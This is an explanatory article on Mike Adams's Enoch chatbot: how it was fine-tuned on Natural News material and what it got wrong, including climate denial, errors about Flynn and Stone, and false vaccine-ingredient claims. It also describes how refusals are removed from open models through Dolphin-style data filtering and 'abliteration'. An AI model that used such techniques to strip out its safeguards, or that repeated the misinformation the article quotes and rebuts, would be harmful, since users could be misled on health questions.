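# Enoch, the Brighteon.AI language model built by Mike Adams

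## Mike Adams, Natural News and the 2023 plan for a chatbot

Enoch is a free chatbot and downloadable language model. Mike Adams, the American founder of the website Natural News, made it from alternative-health, anti-vaccine and conspiracy material so that it would give the answers he thinks ChatGPT and its rivals suppress. It opened on the website Brighteon.AI in the first days of July 2025. Adams first announced it for Friday, 4 July, in Brighteon posts on Telegram, then hinted there on 2 July that visitors might already find it working. Accounts often date Enoch to 2024, but the models Adams released that year belonged to an earlier series called Neo.

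### Natural News and its business

Adams, who calls himself the Health Ranger, runs Natural News, which dates from 2003, when it was called NewsTarget. That date comes from *Anatomy of a Disinformation Empire* (2020), an investigation by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research group that studies extremism and disinformation. Natural News began as an online store and health website and only later filled with pro-Trump content, according to Raw Story's *Right-wing online vitamin store spews conspiracy theories* (2019), which summarises a Daily Beast profile.

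Natural News's health articles oppose vaccination, and some have discouraged chemotherapy for cancer, antiretroviral drugs for HIV and insulin for diabetes. Adams has described vaccines as "medical child abuse". The surgeon David Gorski has written about him since 2006. In an article for the website Science-Based Medicine, Gorski (2021) reported that Adams had blamed chemotherapy for the deaths of Patrick Swayze, Farrah Fawcett and other celebrities with cancer, and had claimed during the pandemic that Covid vaccines were causing a "holocaust" and served a "depopulation agenda".

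The political material grew from 2015, when Adams hired Robert Willis, a hacker who knew how to raise pages in search rankings. Willis later told the technology site Ars Technica how the company produced stories for Donald Trump and against Hillary Clinton. Articles cited others on the company's own sites, and the search bar took readers to the company's own search engine, which showed them more of the same. Willis said he and the office staff joked about the articles they had to write, such as those on lemons curing cancer, and assumed that only a small "ultracrazy" share of readers believed them. Gorski doubts parts of this account, which has Willis building the whole operation from scratch, because Natural News already had over 2 million visitors in December 2014. If the staff did joke like this, some of the text Adams later had available for a language model was written by people who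 thought it was nonsense.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue reports that Twitter, YouTube, Pinterest, Google News and Apple had all removed Natural News before Facebook took down its main page, which had more than 3 million followers, in June 2019. Facebook gave "spam" as its official reason. In May 2020 it also blocked links to NaturalNews.com, NewsTarget.com and Brighteon.com, Adams's own video site, after finding that pages posting those links relied on content farms (businesses that turn out posts in bulk) in Macedonia and the Philippines. The 2019 removal had not kept the network's links off Facebook. The institute found 496 domains, active and inactive, that appeared to belong to the network, and it counted 18,032 links to affiliated sites in public Facebook groups and pages between 1 January and 25 March 2020, more than six months after the main page was taken down.

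Many of these sites lead readers to products for sale. Jonathan Jarry surveyed the sites in 2018 for *Mike Adams Is Building an Alternate Reality Online*, published by McGill University's Office for Science and Society, and counted more than 50. On one, Adams warned readers not to buy chlorella, an alga marketed as a superfood, from anyone but him. Another, NaturalPedia, was a sort of private Wikipedia whose article on naturopathy ended with advertisements for iodine, magnesium and colloidal silver. Customers looking for the old Natural News Store now find a notice, Health Ranger Store's *NaturalNewsGone*, that sends them to a successor shop with the same products and loyalty points.

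Jarry also found that Adams had for some time been building substitutes for other companies' services, including an email service, a social network, and a search engine called Good Gopher, which Adams advertised as free of "corporate propaganda and government disinformation". When Jarry searched for "Washington Post", the results left out the newspaper's website and linked to pages that accused the paper of producing fake news. Adams also ran a portal to the medical literature that was not skewed in this way. When a friend of Jarry's checked it against the 300 newest entries in PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers, all 300 were there.

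### The announcement of December 2023

In early December 2023 Adams said on his podcast, the Health Ranger Report, that he had begun to build a chatbot. *A quack is launching his own AI chatbot in 2024* (2023), which Gorski posted as Orac on his blog Respectful Insolence on 30 December, quotes the Natural News article about the plan at length. The program would be free and open-source, and it would run on the user's own computer without an internet connection. Natural News promised it within 120 days, by the end of March 2024 at the latest. Adams planned to build it from millions of documents by more than 1,000 authors, which his team had acquired over the years, and users would get answers "as if you were talking to the expert authors of this content". He wanted to make Google "utterly worthless" for health questions. The first Neo models came out in April 2024, soon after the deadline.

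Adams presented the plan as a new attempt at an old idea. In 2007 or 2008, he said, he had written a program that analyzed the text of over 1,000 scanned books. He gave it lists of known nutrients, diseases and symptoms, and organs, and it statistically linked items across the lists. If zinc and colds often appeared together, for example, it would record a connection. He published the results as NutrientReference.com and later ran a similar analysis on the papers in PubMed. Few people took to it. Another search engine, in 2019, ran into what he called "challenges" as it grew.

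Adams sensibly explained that the database had failed because people do not like to drill down through layers of data and would rather ask a question in ordinary words. He was less accurate when he called the old program "a kind of a large language model", because it recorded links between terms on lists he had drawn up himself and could not write sentences.

### How a small group can make a chatbot

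A language model produces text by predicting one token at a time. A token is a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Given the words "oranges are rich in vitamin", the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts.

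During training, the model predicts the next token of an existing text, and the software compares the prediction with the actual token. If the model gave that token a probability of p, the penalty is −log p, which is about 4.6 for a probability of 1 in 100 and about 0.7 for 1 in 2. The software then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty. The penalty does not depend on whether the text is true, so training on a false article makes its wording more probable in the same way as training on a true one.

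Adams did not need to train a capable model from scratch, which takes an enormous amount of text and a great many specialised chips. Several companies, including Mistral in France and Microsoft, publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, run and retrain. A developer can use one of these as a base model, which already writes fluent English and holds a good deal of general knowledge. Fine-tuning then continues the training, with the same kind of penalty, on a far smaller set of chosen texts or question-and-answer pairs. The developer only has to change which answers the model is likely to give, so even a media company with a few staff can afford to try. Adams put the cost of Enoch at around $2 million.

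Retrieval, by contrast, does not change the model's parameters. A search program finds documents relevant to a user's question and gives them to the model along with the question, and the model composes its answer from them. The user can then see which document an answer came from. Fine-tuning does not allow this, because training uses thousands of texts to adjust the same set of parameters. So a fine-tuned model could not really deliver the conversation with expert authors that Adams had promised. Its answers would blend all of the authors with whatever remained of the base model.

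### Adams's case for the project

The way Adams argues makes him easy to dismiss. In the announcement he called Wikipedia "a tool of the CIA", and in July 2025 he told his Brighteon followers on Telegram that the CIA entirely controls ChatGPT. No good evidence supports either claim, and his case is better without them because it doesn't depend on them.

The company that makes a chatbot chooses its training texts and which answers the fine-tuning should reward, and users can inspect few of these choices. Others share Adams's worry about this. In *The Chatbot Culture Wars Are Here*, a New York Times column from July 2025, Roose described a wider fight over whether ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini lean politically, with conservatives targeting the companies. A person who distrusts a model's maker has a fair reason to want other models to choose from, but that is not a reason to believe Enoch. The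 same concern applies to it, because Adams chose its texts with a definite view in mind.

Adams also points to the removals. If a handful of companies decide what people can find, and those companies defer to official medical opinion, people may be unable to find a treatment that officials wrongly reject. He said in the announcement that free speech depends on "the ability to access knowledge". The platforms did remove Natural News, and even Gorski grants in Respectful Insolence that Adams "has a point" about the dominance of large technology and drug companies. But Facebook's official reason for acting was spam and content farms, which fits Adams's account of the motive less well.

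His argument for a local copy is the most solid. A website needs a hosting company, and it needs search engines and social networks to send it readers. Any of these can drop it, but a file on a laptop needs none of them. Once people have downloaded a model, its maker's enemies cannot recall it or alter its answers, and no server operator sees the questions, which matters when they are about illness. Adams made this point again when a 12-billion-parameter Enoch began to ship on phones and notebooks. Brighteon said it ran at five or six tokens a second, or roughly four words, without a graphics chip. The advantages of a local copy apply to any open-weight model, whatever it contains. So does the risk that if a model gives a dangerous dose for a herbal remedy, no one can correct the copies people have already downloaded.

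### Gorski's reply

Gorski did not expect a real language model. In Respectful Insolence, he wondered whether Adams would just rename his old search algorithms "AI", and in the comments he doubted that Adams had anything like the expertise for the job. He was wrong, probably because he was thinking of what it takes to build a model from scratch.

The same assumption weakens Gorski's point about the size of the data. He wrote that millions of documents are not many, and quoted figures of 570 gigabytes of text and 175 billion parameters for the original ChatGPT model. If Adams had five million documents of 1,000 words each, they would come to about 30 gigabytes, or a twentieth of the ChatGPT figure. That would be little text for training a model from scratch, but it is a lot for fine-tuning. One of Gorski's commenters remarked at the time that Adams had more than enough on his website to fine-tune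 a chatbot into recommending his supplements.

Gorski's complaint that the data are biased holds up much better. He guessed that Adams would train on the contents of his own websites, and Greece Fact Check (2025) later described Neo as the product of more than 100,000 Natural News articles. Gorski's rule that an AI is only as good as its dataset is a little too strong for a fine-tuned model, which keeps much of what its base model learned. But it is about right on vaccines or cancer, where the new texts all take the same side. Adams would presumably answer that the mainstream data are the biased ones. Settling that requires checking the chatbot's answers against evidence from outside both datasets, such as what happens to measles cases when vaccination rates fall.

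Gorski also thinks that Adams wants to sell "quackery" and that anything based on science threatens those sales. He points to a career that ran from warnings about the Y2K computer bug, through email software that helped clients get mass advertising past spam filters, to supplements and survival supplies. The shop and the chlorella page support this view. A free program that works offline fits it less well, but free articles have advertised the shop for years, and a free chatbot could do the same. Adams may well both believe what he publishes and profit from it.

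Gorski's last worry in the post was that Adams might be in the "vanguard" of ideologically driven developers, each with a chatbot for a particular kind of misinformation. He expected that this was so, and he had good grounds, whatever Adams's own motives or skill. At the end of 2023, base models were free to download and the methods of fine-tuning them were public. Neither was specific to health, so anyone with a large archive and a cause could do what Adams proposed.

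## How the Neo and Enoch models were built, 2024 to 2025

The Consumer Wellness Center (CWC), Adams's nonprofit, released the first Neo models in April 2024. His group tried four base models. Phi-2, from Microsoft, has 2.7 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B has about 7 billion. The remaining two, BioMistral and Dolphin, were other developers' versions of Mistral 7B. BioMistral was trained further on biomedical papers, and Dolphin was trained to stop refusing requests. All four are small enough to run on a good home computer, as Adams had promised.

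Adams said his group transcribed recordings, reworded the text, cut it into segments, turned the segments into question-and-answer pairs, and trained the base model on the pairs. Rewording gives the model the same claim in different sentences, so it is more likely to learn the claim than to memorise one sentence. The question-and-answer step probably matters most. If an article reports that a herbalist cures colds with elderberry, a pair made from it might ask what cures a cold and answer "elderberry". The pair omits the herbalist and any doubts in the article, so the model learns to state the claim as fact.

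Nobody could write such pairs by hand for millions of pages, so another language model presumably wrote most of them. Its mistakes would then have entered the training set, along with transcription errors such as misheard doses, which look just like correct ones.

### Removing refusals and training in opinions

Adams presents his models as free of censorship. In an October 2025 Telegram post, *We've just launched our newest AI engine at BrightU.ai*, he wrote that his engine overcomes the "biases and guardrails" of its rivals. Biases and guardrails are different, and developers change them in different ways.

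Guardrails are mostly refusals, which chatbot companies teach their models by fine-tuning them on examples of declining requests, such as one for a bomb recipe. Dolphin's developer trained on data without such examples. On the model card (the description published with a model) for Hugging Face's *Dolphin 2.6 Mistral 7b*, the developer reports filtering the dataset "to remove alignment and bias" to make the model "more compliant", and advises anyone who plans to offer the model to others to add their own safeguards. On the card for a related model, Hugging Face's *Venice Role Play Uncensored GGUF*, the developer promises that Dolphin will not impose its ethics and that the user decides the guidelines.

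A model of this kind should write a leaflet for or against vaccination equally readily. If asked directly whether vaccines cause autism, it will most likely give the same answer as its base model, because the filtering added no new text on the subject. Adams's training replaces the base model's answer to such direct questions with one he prefers, whether or not the user wanted a model with a position. The Neo version built on Dolphin combined both methods, since Dolphin's refusals had already been reduced and Adams's training then added opinions.

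If Adams had only wanted a model that doesn't refuse requests, he could have downloaded Dolphin. Getting such a model has since become even easier. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from 2026, describes "abliteration", a method of altering a model's weights to remove its ability to refuse. Hugging Face, the website where developers share models, listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and over 6,000 at the time of the story.

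Adams has a reasonable answer to this. Removing refusals leaves in place the base model's opinions, which came from texts its maker chose, so a person who thinks those opinions are wrong has to train against them. But training against a bias can overshoot, and CWC has not published any outside measure of accuracy, which a developer needs in order to know when to stop.

### Why the old answers came back

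Adams was fairly open about Neo's faults. The models repeated themselves, gave wrong answers, and reverted to the base model's original views when users asked about subjects or wrote in languages that his training had not covered.

The relapses follow from how fine-tuning works. The parameters that it adjusts also produce the answers to every other question. How far another answer moves depends on how much the two questions rely on the same parameters in the same way. (To a first approximation, the effect is proportional to the dot product of their gradients, which are the lists of small parameter changes that would make each answer more likely.)

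Some invented numbers show the pattern. Suppose the base model gives a probability of 0.9 to "yes" and 0.1 to "no" when a user asks whether a certain vaccine is safe. The log-odds of "yes" are ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Let fine-tuning on that very question lower them by 4.4, and let k be the overlap between that question and another one on which the base model is equally confident. The log-odds on the other question become 2.2 − 4.4k:

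| Question | Overlap k | New log-odds | Probability of the base model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained question | 1 | −2.2 | 0.10 |
| A closely related question | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A distant subject, or another language | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.85 |

So the trained answer flips, the related one becomes about equally likely to go either way, and the distant one barely changes. The effect on a German question about the same vaccine probably falls somewhere in between, because a model processes meaning partly in a way shared across languages and partly separately for each. In practice, it is hard to predict how much questions overlap, and in experiments, harmful fine-tuning has affected answers on subjects far from the training set.

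A developer can strengthen the effect of training by repeating the same examples. This leads to overfitting, in which the model memorizes the wording of its examples and handles everything else worse. Overfitting may well have contributed to Neo's repetition, though small models are prone to repetition anyway. A developer can also cover more subjects, but that takes far more text. Adams's later claims are mostly about how much text he had.

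### From Neo to Enoch

In January 2025 Adams said on the podcast Man in America that he had founded a software company in the 1990s and written a lot of code. He said he had spent about fifteen months on a model called Enoch and would release it, free and open-source, on 1 March or a few days sooner. It opened four months late. In the launch posts on Brighteon, he said the work had taken about 20 months and cost less than $2 million. Both accounts imply that work began in October or November 2023, just before he announced the project, so they are consistent with each other.

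They also show that the 20 months include the work on Neo. The downloadable Enoch is a fine-tuned version of Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model. Mistral and the chipmaker Nvidia released that model in July 2024, according to *Mistral NeMo*, an entry in the OSAI Index, a Dutch-funded register of how open AI models are. Adams's group therefore could not have been training it during roughly the first eight of the 20 months. They were presumably collecting and cleaning text, and practising on the smaller models.

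Mistral Nemo suited the project because its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone modify and redistribute the model. The OSAI Index found only one remark about its training data, which was that a large proportion was multilingual text and code. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much text about herbs or vaccines the model had been trained on before Adams began.

### The model card

The Consumer Wellness Center (CWC) says on its Hugging Face model card that it used supervised fine-tuning for the downloadable model, which means training on prompts paired with the answers the developer wants. CWC wanted to overcome a "pro-pharma bias" that it finds in nearly all base models. The training set contains over 100 million pages of science papers, transcripts, books and articles, "selected through algorithmic classification", and excludes user comments and chats. CWC recommends a context window of 8,192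 tokens, so the question, the answer and any earlier conversation should together stay under about 6,000 words.

The remark about classification matters more than the page count. A program decided which pages to include, and if it favoured pages that agreed with Adams, that selection largely determined the model's opinions. CWC has not said what criteria the program used.

CWC also credits its methods with "very strong vector db alterations", but fine-tuning does not alter a vector database. Such a database stores passages of text, each with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, so retrieval systems can search for the passages closest to a question. Developers alter the database by adding or deleting passages. CWC also states on the card that the model has knowledge like that of a retrieval system without using retrieval, which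 rules out a database. Perhaps Adams was thinking of the lists of numbers that a language model uses internally to represent words, which do change in training. If so, he confused the terms, and the phrase gives no reason to doubt that CWC fine-tuned the model.

The missing database matters to users because, without it, they have no passage to check when the model fills a gap with a plausible guess. In November 2025 Adams described Enoch on Brighteon as the "compressed knowledge" of more than 10,000 books and hundreds of millions of pages. An ordinary compressed file can be restored word for word, but Enoch is too small to hold that much text. At about 2,000 characters a page, 100 million pages come to about 200 gigabytes. The download stores most of its 12 billion parameters in about 4 bits each, so the file is around 7 gigabytes, and it also has to hold everything Mistral Nemo had learned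 before. The model can retain the general sense of its texts and the claims they repeat most often, but it will have lost most of the rest.

### Which model answered in July 2025

The model card does not use the name Enoch. The link to Enoch comes from a copy of the file that Hugging Face user etemiz posted with "CWC-Enoch-251014" in its title. Adams's posts support the link, since in November he described the downloadable Enoch as a 12-billion-parameter model.

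The model in etemiz's copy is probably not the one that visitors to Brighteon.AI used in July. In October, Adams announced a "newest AI engine", Enoch 2.0, on a different site, BrightU.AI. The copy's filename includes "v2" and 251014, which appears to be the date 14 October 2025, a few days after that announcement. The user also calls it CWC's latest fine-tune, "a lot better" than the previous one and with less overfitting. The July site may have run that previous version, which may have been based on Mistral Nemo. However, there is no base model or size in the launch posts, and Adams and CWC have published nothing that confirms either guess.

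The praise comes from a sympathiser, who also wrote Hugging Face's *AHA Leaderboard* (2025). It ranks models by comparing them with a few that the user selected as "ground truth", so "better" may just mean closer to those. The user's remark about overfitting is more useful, because a supporter had little reason to invent a fault in the earlier version.

The website may also differ from the download in more than its version number. In October Adams wrote on Brighteon that he had combined Enoch with a "massive intelligence document repository" to predict the effects of Donald Trump's tariffs on China, which sounds like retrieval. If the public site also uses retrieval, or gives the model standing instructions, its answers could differ from those of the same model downloaded to a laptop.

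### How much text

The claims about data have grown over time, though they do not all describe the same thing.

| Date | Source | What it describes | Amount claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Natural News, quoted in Respectful Insolence | The planned chatbot | Millions of documents by over 1,000 authors |
| April 2024 | Adams, at the Neo release | Neo | Millions of pages |
| June 2025 | Press (Greece Fact Check) | Neo | Over 100,000 Natural News articles |
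| October 2025 | *We've just launched our newest AI engine at BrightU.ai* | The new engine | "Millions of pages" in one post, "hundreds of millions" in another |
| October 2025 | Brighteon | The tariff analysis | Nearly a billion pages |
| Undated; file apparently from October 2025 | Consumer Wellness Center | The 12-billion-parameter download | Over 100 million pages |
| November 2025 | Brighteon | Enoch | Over 10,000 books and hundreds of millions of pages |

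Some of the differences have innocent explanations. The billion pages seem to be documents that a program consults, and they were not necessarily used in training. Adams may sometimes count everything he collected and sometimes only what passed the filter. The press figure for Neo covers articles from one website, and those articles could be part of a larger set.

The 100 million pages are harder to account for. At 300 pages each, 10,000 books supply 3 million pages, or 3% of the total. A hundred thousand articles add a few hundred thousand pages. Nearly all the rest would have to be transcripts and science papers. If they were all ten-page papers, Adams would need almost 10 million of them. Yet in November he promised that the next model would use a "much larger" set, with millions of new science papers. Three million papers would add 30 million pages, or at most 15%, to a set that already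 held hundreds of millions. He may have been speaking loosely, but the two claims are more consistent if the existing set is smaller than he says.

### Could $2 million pay for it?

Computing cost provides another rough check. Neither Adams nor CWC has published a calculation, so the figures here are an independent estimate, based partly on guesses about page length and hardware.

At 500 tokens a page, 100 million pages make 50 billion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. One pass through the text therefore needs

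6 × 12 billion × 50 billion = 3.6 × 10²¹ operations.

An Nvidia A40, a data-centre card that a small company could afford, performs at most about 150 trillion suitable operations a second. Eight of them running at 40% of that speed would finish in about 87 days. Renting them at an assumed $1 per card per hour would cost around $17,000.

So training on the claimed data would use less than 1% of the claimed budget, leaving the rest for staff, data preparation, failed runs and the website. Even 300 million pages would take about nine months on the same eight cards, which fits in the time between the release of Mistral Nemo and October 2025.

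This is weak evidence that Adams used that much text, because the budget would fit a far smaller set just as well. A hundred thousand articles of 1,000 tokens each make 100 million tokens, which the same cards would process in about four hours. Fifty billion tokens would also be unusually large for supervised fine-tuning, which normally uses a modest set of worked examples. CWC may have condensed its 100 million pages into far fewer question-and-answer pairs. In that case, both the page count and the description of the method could be accurate, but the model would have been trained on only a fraction of the pages.

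### What outsiders can check

CWC has published the finished weights, the name of the base model and a short model card. It has not published the training set, a list of the books, the code, the filter or the question-and-answer pairs. Adams promised on Man in America that the model would be open-source, but Enoch is only open-weight. The card includes no test results to support CWC's claim that the model outperforms "far larger" ones that use retrieval.

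Anyone can still use the weights to compare Enoch's answers with Mistral Nemo's and see which ones the training changed. A researcher could also give both models the opening lines of passages from a particular book. If Enoch continued them word for word and Mistral Nemo could not, CWC very likely trained on that book or on something that quotes it. No such test can count the pages CWC used, because a model keeps little trace of a text that it was trained on only once, so the only evidence for the figure of 100 million is CWC's own statement.

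## Enoch's launch in July 2025, its answers and its spread

Most of what outsiders know about Enoch's early answers comes from Adams, who posted a series of prompts and replies on Telegram around 1 July 2025. In the same posts, he promised a free service without advertisements and called Enoch the only AI engine in the world "trained on reality". His broadcast on 2 July had a segment on Enoch's character limits, so the site was probably open by then, two days before the date he had announced.

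Adams wanted writers as well as readers to use Enoch. He wrote that it would let "every alternative media journalist" quickly research subjects such as vaccines, the "stolen" 2020 election, 9/11 and free energy. It could also edit and translate stories, suggest headlines and write social media posts. A wrong answer can do more harm when a writer believes it, because the writer may pass it on to thousands of people who don't know that it came from a chatbot.

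In October 2025, Natural News published a long forecast about tariffs that Adams had produced with Enoch. His group trains its models partly on articles, so Enoch's mistakes could end up in its successor's training data unless someone filters out machine-written articles.

### The "reality-based" score

Adams wrote on Telegram that Enoch had beaten ChatGPT in "reality-based scoring", and said when announcing a podcast that it had beaten Grok too. His launch posts don't include the scores, the questions or an answer key, or say who did the grading. The podcast has a chapter on the scoring that lasts just over three minutes.

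Adams wrote that beating ChatGPT "wasn't that hard" because the CIA uses it to spread fake history and fake science. He therefore seems to have marked ChatGPT down for giving the answers that most historians and scientists would give. In an October post, he similarly judged a new tool for analysing ingredients by his own views. He called monosodium glutamate "a dangerous excitotoxin", then entered it into the tool and declared the result "100% right on". The US Food and Drug Administration classes monosodium glutamate as generally recognised as safe.

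Adams could fairly reply that somebody has to write the answer key for any test. But critics can't dispute particular items on this test the way they can when researchers publish their questions and answers.

Forecasts avoid the problem because they can be checked against events. The tariff forecast, which Adams summarised on Telegram, was that a lasting 100% tariff on Chinese goods would push US inflation to 15–20% and unemployment above 12% within a year, and that NATO would splinter. President Trump dropped the threatened tariff before it took effect, so the forecast was never properly tested. Tariffs on most Chinese goods had already been above 100% for about a month that spring without causing a collapse, but this is only weak evidence against the forecast because a month is a short time.

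### The climate answer

One of Adams's sample prompts asked Enoch to explain in detail "why climate change is a junk science hoax". Enoch's answer gave nine points in support. The eighth was that the hoax's ultimate goal is to reduce the world's population through famine, poverty and war.

Some of the points contradict each other. The second is that global temperatures have not risen for two decades. The third is that the "current warming trend" is natural, the fourth that a more active sun may be a likelier cause of warming than greenhouse gases, and the fifth that carbon dioxide is rising in response to warming. If temperatures had been flat for twenty years, there would have been no warming for the sun to cause and none to raise carbon dioxide. People who doubt climate science have made each of these arguments, though not always the same people or at the same time, and a model trained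 on all their texts can easily combine the arguments in one list.

The main factual claims are also wrong. In NASA's temperature record, every year from 2015 to 2024 was warmer than any year before 2015. Satellites have measured the sun's output since 1978 and found no increase that could explain the warming. Scientists did debate whether surface warming had paused or slowed between about 1998 and 2012, so the answer was roughly a decade out of date.

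The carbon dioxide argument contains some truth. As the ice ages ended, some warming came first, and the oceans then released carbon dioxide, which caused more warming. But people now emit about twice as much carbon dioxide each year as the atmosphere gains, so the oceans and land must be absorbing the gas overall and cannot be the source of the increase.

### Michael Flynn and Roger Stone

Two other prompts concerned allies of Trump. Adams asked how the deep state "under Joe Biden" had tried to destroy Michael Flynn, Trump's first national security adviser, and Enoch answered as if the whole affair had happened during Biden's administration. Court and White House records show that it happened during Trump's. Flynn resigned in February 2017 and pleaded guilty that December to making false statements to the FBI. Trump pardoned him in November 2020, two months before Biden took office.

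The answer mentions Flynn's job under Trump and his resignation but gives no dates, so a reader can't check the premise against it. It also omits the guilty plea and the pardon. Flynn's supporters have a serious argument, because in May 2020 the Justice Department itself asked to drop the case, saying the FBI had no proper basis for the interview in which Flynn made the statements. Enoch could have defended Flynn on those grounds without moving the events into another presidency.

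Enoch's answer about Stone, a political consultant and long-time adviser to Trump, was more detailed. It correctly described a televised FBI raid on his Florida home in January 2019, seven charges and a 40-month sentence. But it said the judge had reduced the sentence to 40 days of home confinement because of the pandemic. In fact, the White House announced on 10 July 2020 that Trump had commuted the sentence that day, and Stone did not go to prison.

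Enoch probably made this mistake by merging the commutation with an earlier court order and taking the number 40 from the original sentence. In that order, from June 2020, the judge let Stone report to prison two weeks late because of the virus and confined him to his home in the meantime. A model that stores an imprecise summary of its texts often fills gaps this way.

The answer also describes Stone as having cooperated with prosecutors, although a jury convicted him of obstructing Congress, lying to it and tampering with a witness. It attributes the original prosecutors' withdrawal to deep state pressure on the case. The four withdrew after senior Justice Department officials overruled their recommendation of seven to nine years in prison and asked for a shorter sentence, so the pressure favoured Stone.

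The mistake about the sentence looks like ordinary unreliability in a small model. Adams's bias does not explain it, because a president rescuing his friend from the deep state would have suited Adams's story much better than a lenient judge. The mistake is as much of a problem for users who share his politics as for those who don't.

### The rosemary tincture

Adams also posted a recipe for a rosemary tincture, an extract made by steeping the herb in alcohol. It drew about 185 reactions on Telegram, while the climate, Flynn and Stone answers drew fewer than 100 each, so his followers seem to have preferred it to the political answers.

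The user follows the ordinary method of chopping fresh leaves, covering them with strong alcohol, leaving the jar in the dark for two to four weeks, then straining and bottling the liquid. But the quantities are inconsistent. The recipe uses about 4 to 6 grams of leaves and two to three times as much alcohol, which makes 8 to 18 millilitres. The dose is 2 to 5 millilitres three times a day, or 6 to 15 millilitres daily. The user is told that the liquid keeps for several years, but at this dose a batch would last between half a day and three days and take weeks to replace.

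The answer includes advice to start with a lower dose, but no warning about pregnancy or taking the tincture with medicines, and no mention of what the tincture treats. The European Medicines Agency does not recommend medicinal rosemary leaf during pregnancy because there is too little safety data. The danger to most healthy adults is small, since rosemary is a kitchen herb. If Enoch's answers about stronger plants also lack these warnings, people who follow them could be harmed.

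### What the sample prompts can show

The climate, Flynn and Stone questions all presuppose their answers, and the replies show that Enoch accepts false premises at least some of the time. Adams used the replies as advertisements, so they also show what he considers a good answer.

Adams's samples are poor evidence of what Enoch would tell someone who simply asked whether the climate is warming. Chatbots with no special training on the subject also sometimes go along with a user's premise. A tester could check whether Enoch is doing the same by asking it once why climate change is a hoax and once why the evidence for climate change is strong. If it agrees both times, it is following the user, but if it accepts the first premise and disputes the second, its training has given it a position. Adams's training makes the second result more likely, but his samples include no such pair of questions.

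The samples also don't show how often Enoch gives answers like these, because Adams chose which ones to post. If Enoch produced an answer he liked only 30% of the time, he would still have had a 97% chance of getting at least one in ten attempts (1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97). Readers can't tell whether he posted his first attempts, though he may well have.

Adams later asked Enoch on Telegram which chemicals are typically used in cloud seeding, which was the closest to a neutral question in his posts. Enoch correctly named silver iodide, whose crystals resemble ice closely enough for ice to form on them. Adams suggested that this might explain "blue water" falling from the sky, although silver iodide is a yellowish solid that barely dissolves in water.

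### Against Gemini and Grok

In November 2025, within days of the release of Google's Gemini 3 and xAI's Grok 4.1, Adams's website Natural News published a comparison, *Brighteon AI outperforms Google and X in exposing COVID vaccine risks* (2025). According to its summary, the two rivals "parrot pharmaceutical industry talking points", while Brighteon AI describes the vaccines' alleged dangers, including fraudulent trial data and toxic ingredients such as graphene oxide and aluminium.

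The official ingredient lists for the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines include messenger RNA, fats, salts or buffers, and sugar, but no graphene oxide or aluminium. Some Covid vaccines used in other countries, such as China's CoronaVac, do contain an aluminium compound, so that part of the claim is true of certain products. The graphene oxide claim is false, yet Natural News presents it as a reason to prefer its own chatbot, so its comparison ranks the less accurate answer higher.

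Enoch could have criticised the vaccines accurately. The US labels for both mRNA vaccines warn of heart inflammation, which is most common in young men. In 2021 the BMJ, a British medical journal, reported a former employee's allegations that a contractor had falsified data in Pfizer's trial. The contractor had enrolled about 1,000 of the roughly 44,000 participants. A worried person could reasonably ask about these allegations, but they fall far short of showing that the whole trial was fraudulent.

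No independent group appears to have published a scored test of Enoch. The closest is etemiz's AHA Leaderboard on Hugging Face, but it only measures agreement with a few chosen models, apparently including one by Adams. The leaderboard dates from March 2025, before Enoch came out, so that model was presumably a version of Neo, Enoch's predecessor. A good score for Enoch would then partly reflect its similarity to Neo.

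### From Brighteon.AI to BrightKB

Adams has since released or announced several more products under similar names.

| Date | Product | What it offers | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Brighteon.AI | Chatbot for research and writing | Enoch |
| October 2025 | BrightU.AI | Chatbot, coaches, ingredient checker and a download | Enoch 2.0 |
| November 2025 | Above Phone devices | Offline copy on phones and notebooks | Enoch, 12 billion parameters |
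| By June 2026 | BrightAnswers.ai | Research engine with an index of documents | Unclear |
| November 2026 | BrightKB.com | "Knowledge engine" that runs on the user's computer | Unclear |

Enoch 2.0 came with unlimited free use and two "coaches", one for wellness and one for finance. Adams said the wellness coach knew more about health and herbs than any human doctor. He said he had trained the finance coach on interviews with Peter Schiff and other advocates of gold and sound money. In the same weeks, he was directing followers to a precious-metals dealer through his own web address, MetalsWithMike.com. He did not say that the coaches recommend particular products or dealers, but coaches trained to favour gold and herbs steer users towards the kinds of goods he sells or promotes.

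The Ingredients Analyzer followed a few days later. A user enters a food, a cosmetic or a list of ingredients, and the tool returns risks, benefits and a safety rating. Adams said the tool was based on the same two years of collected data as his models, although a rating can look like the result of a measurement. If the ratings come from the model, they have the same weaknesses as its other answers.

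In November Above Phone, a company that sells phones without Google's software, began shipping devices with Enoch installed. Adams wrote on Telegram that the phones could also transcribe speech locally, so owners could talk to the model without an internet connection. He reported a speed of five or six tokens a second, which means a 300-word answer would take more than a minute. *Using the Right AI for the Right Job*, an Above Phone newsletter by tbot, also advertises notebook computers with the model preinstalled, though anyone can download it. The website coaches are less private. Adams said the finance coach needed only a working email address, but the operator could still use that address to connect questions with a person.

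Adams was already using another name, BrightLearn, in July 2025 for AI-made video reviews of books on herbs and similar subjects. By June 2026 he was promoting BrightAnswers.ai. Natural News' *We Just Supercharged BrightAnswers.ai with 8,000+ Articles from Dr. Chris Martenson* (2026) describes it as a "decentralized research engine" with hundreds of millions of pages "indexed in-house", although an index on a company's own computers would not normally be called decentralised. Martenson runs the economics and finance website Peak Prosperity. The index suggests that BrightAnswers.ai retrieves articles when it answers questions, which would let Adams add Martenson's 8,000 articles without retraining a model.

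The index is about as large as the training set Adams had claimed for Enoch eight months earlier. He may have used the whole collection for both, but it seems more likely that the figure always described the collection and that he trained Enoch on only part of it.

Adams did not name Enoch when he introduced the June upgrade, so it is unclear whether Enoch writes the answers on BrightAnswers.ai. A retrieval system can work with any capable language model, so he could replace Enoch there without users noticing much beyond a change of style.

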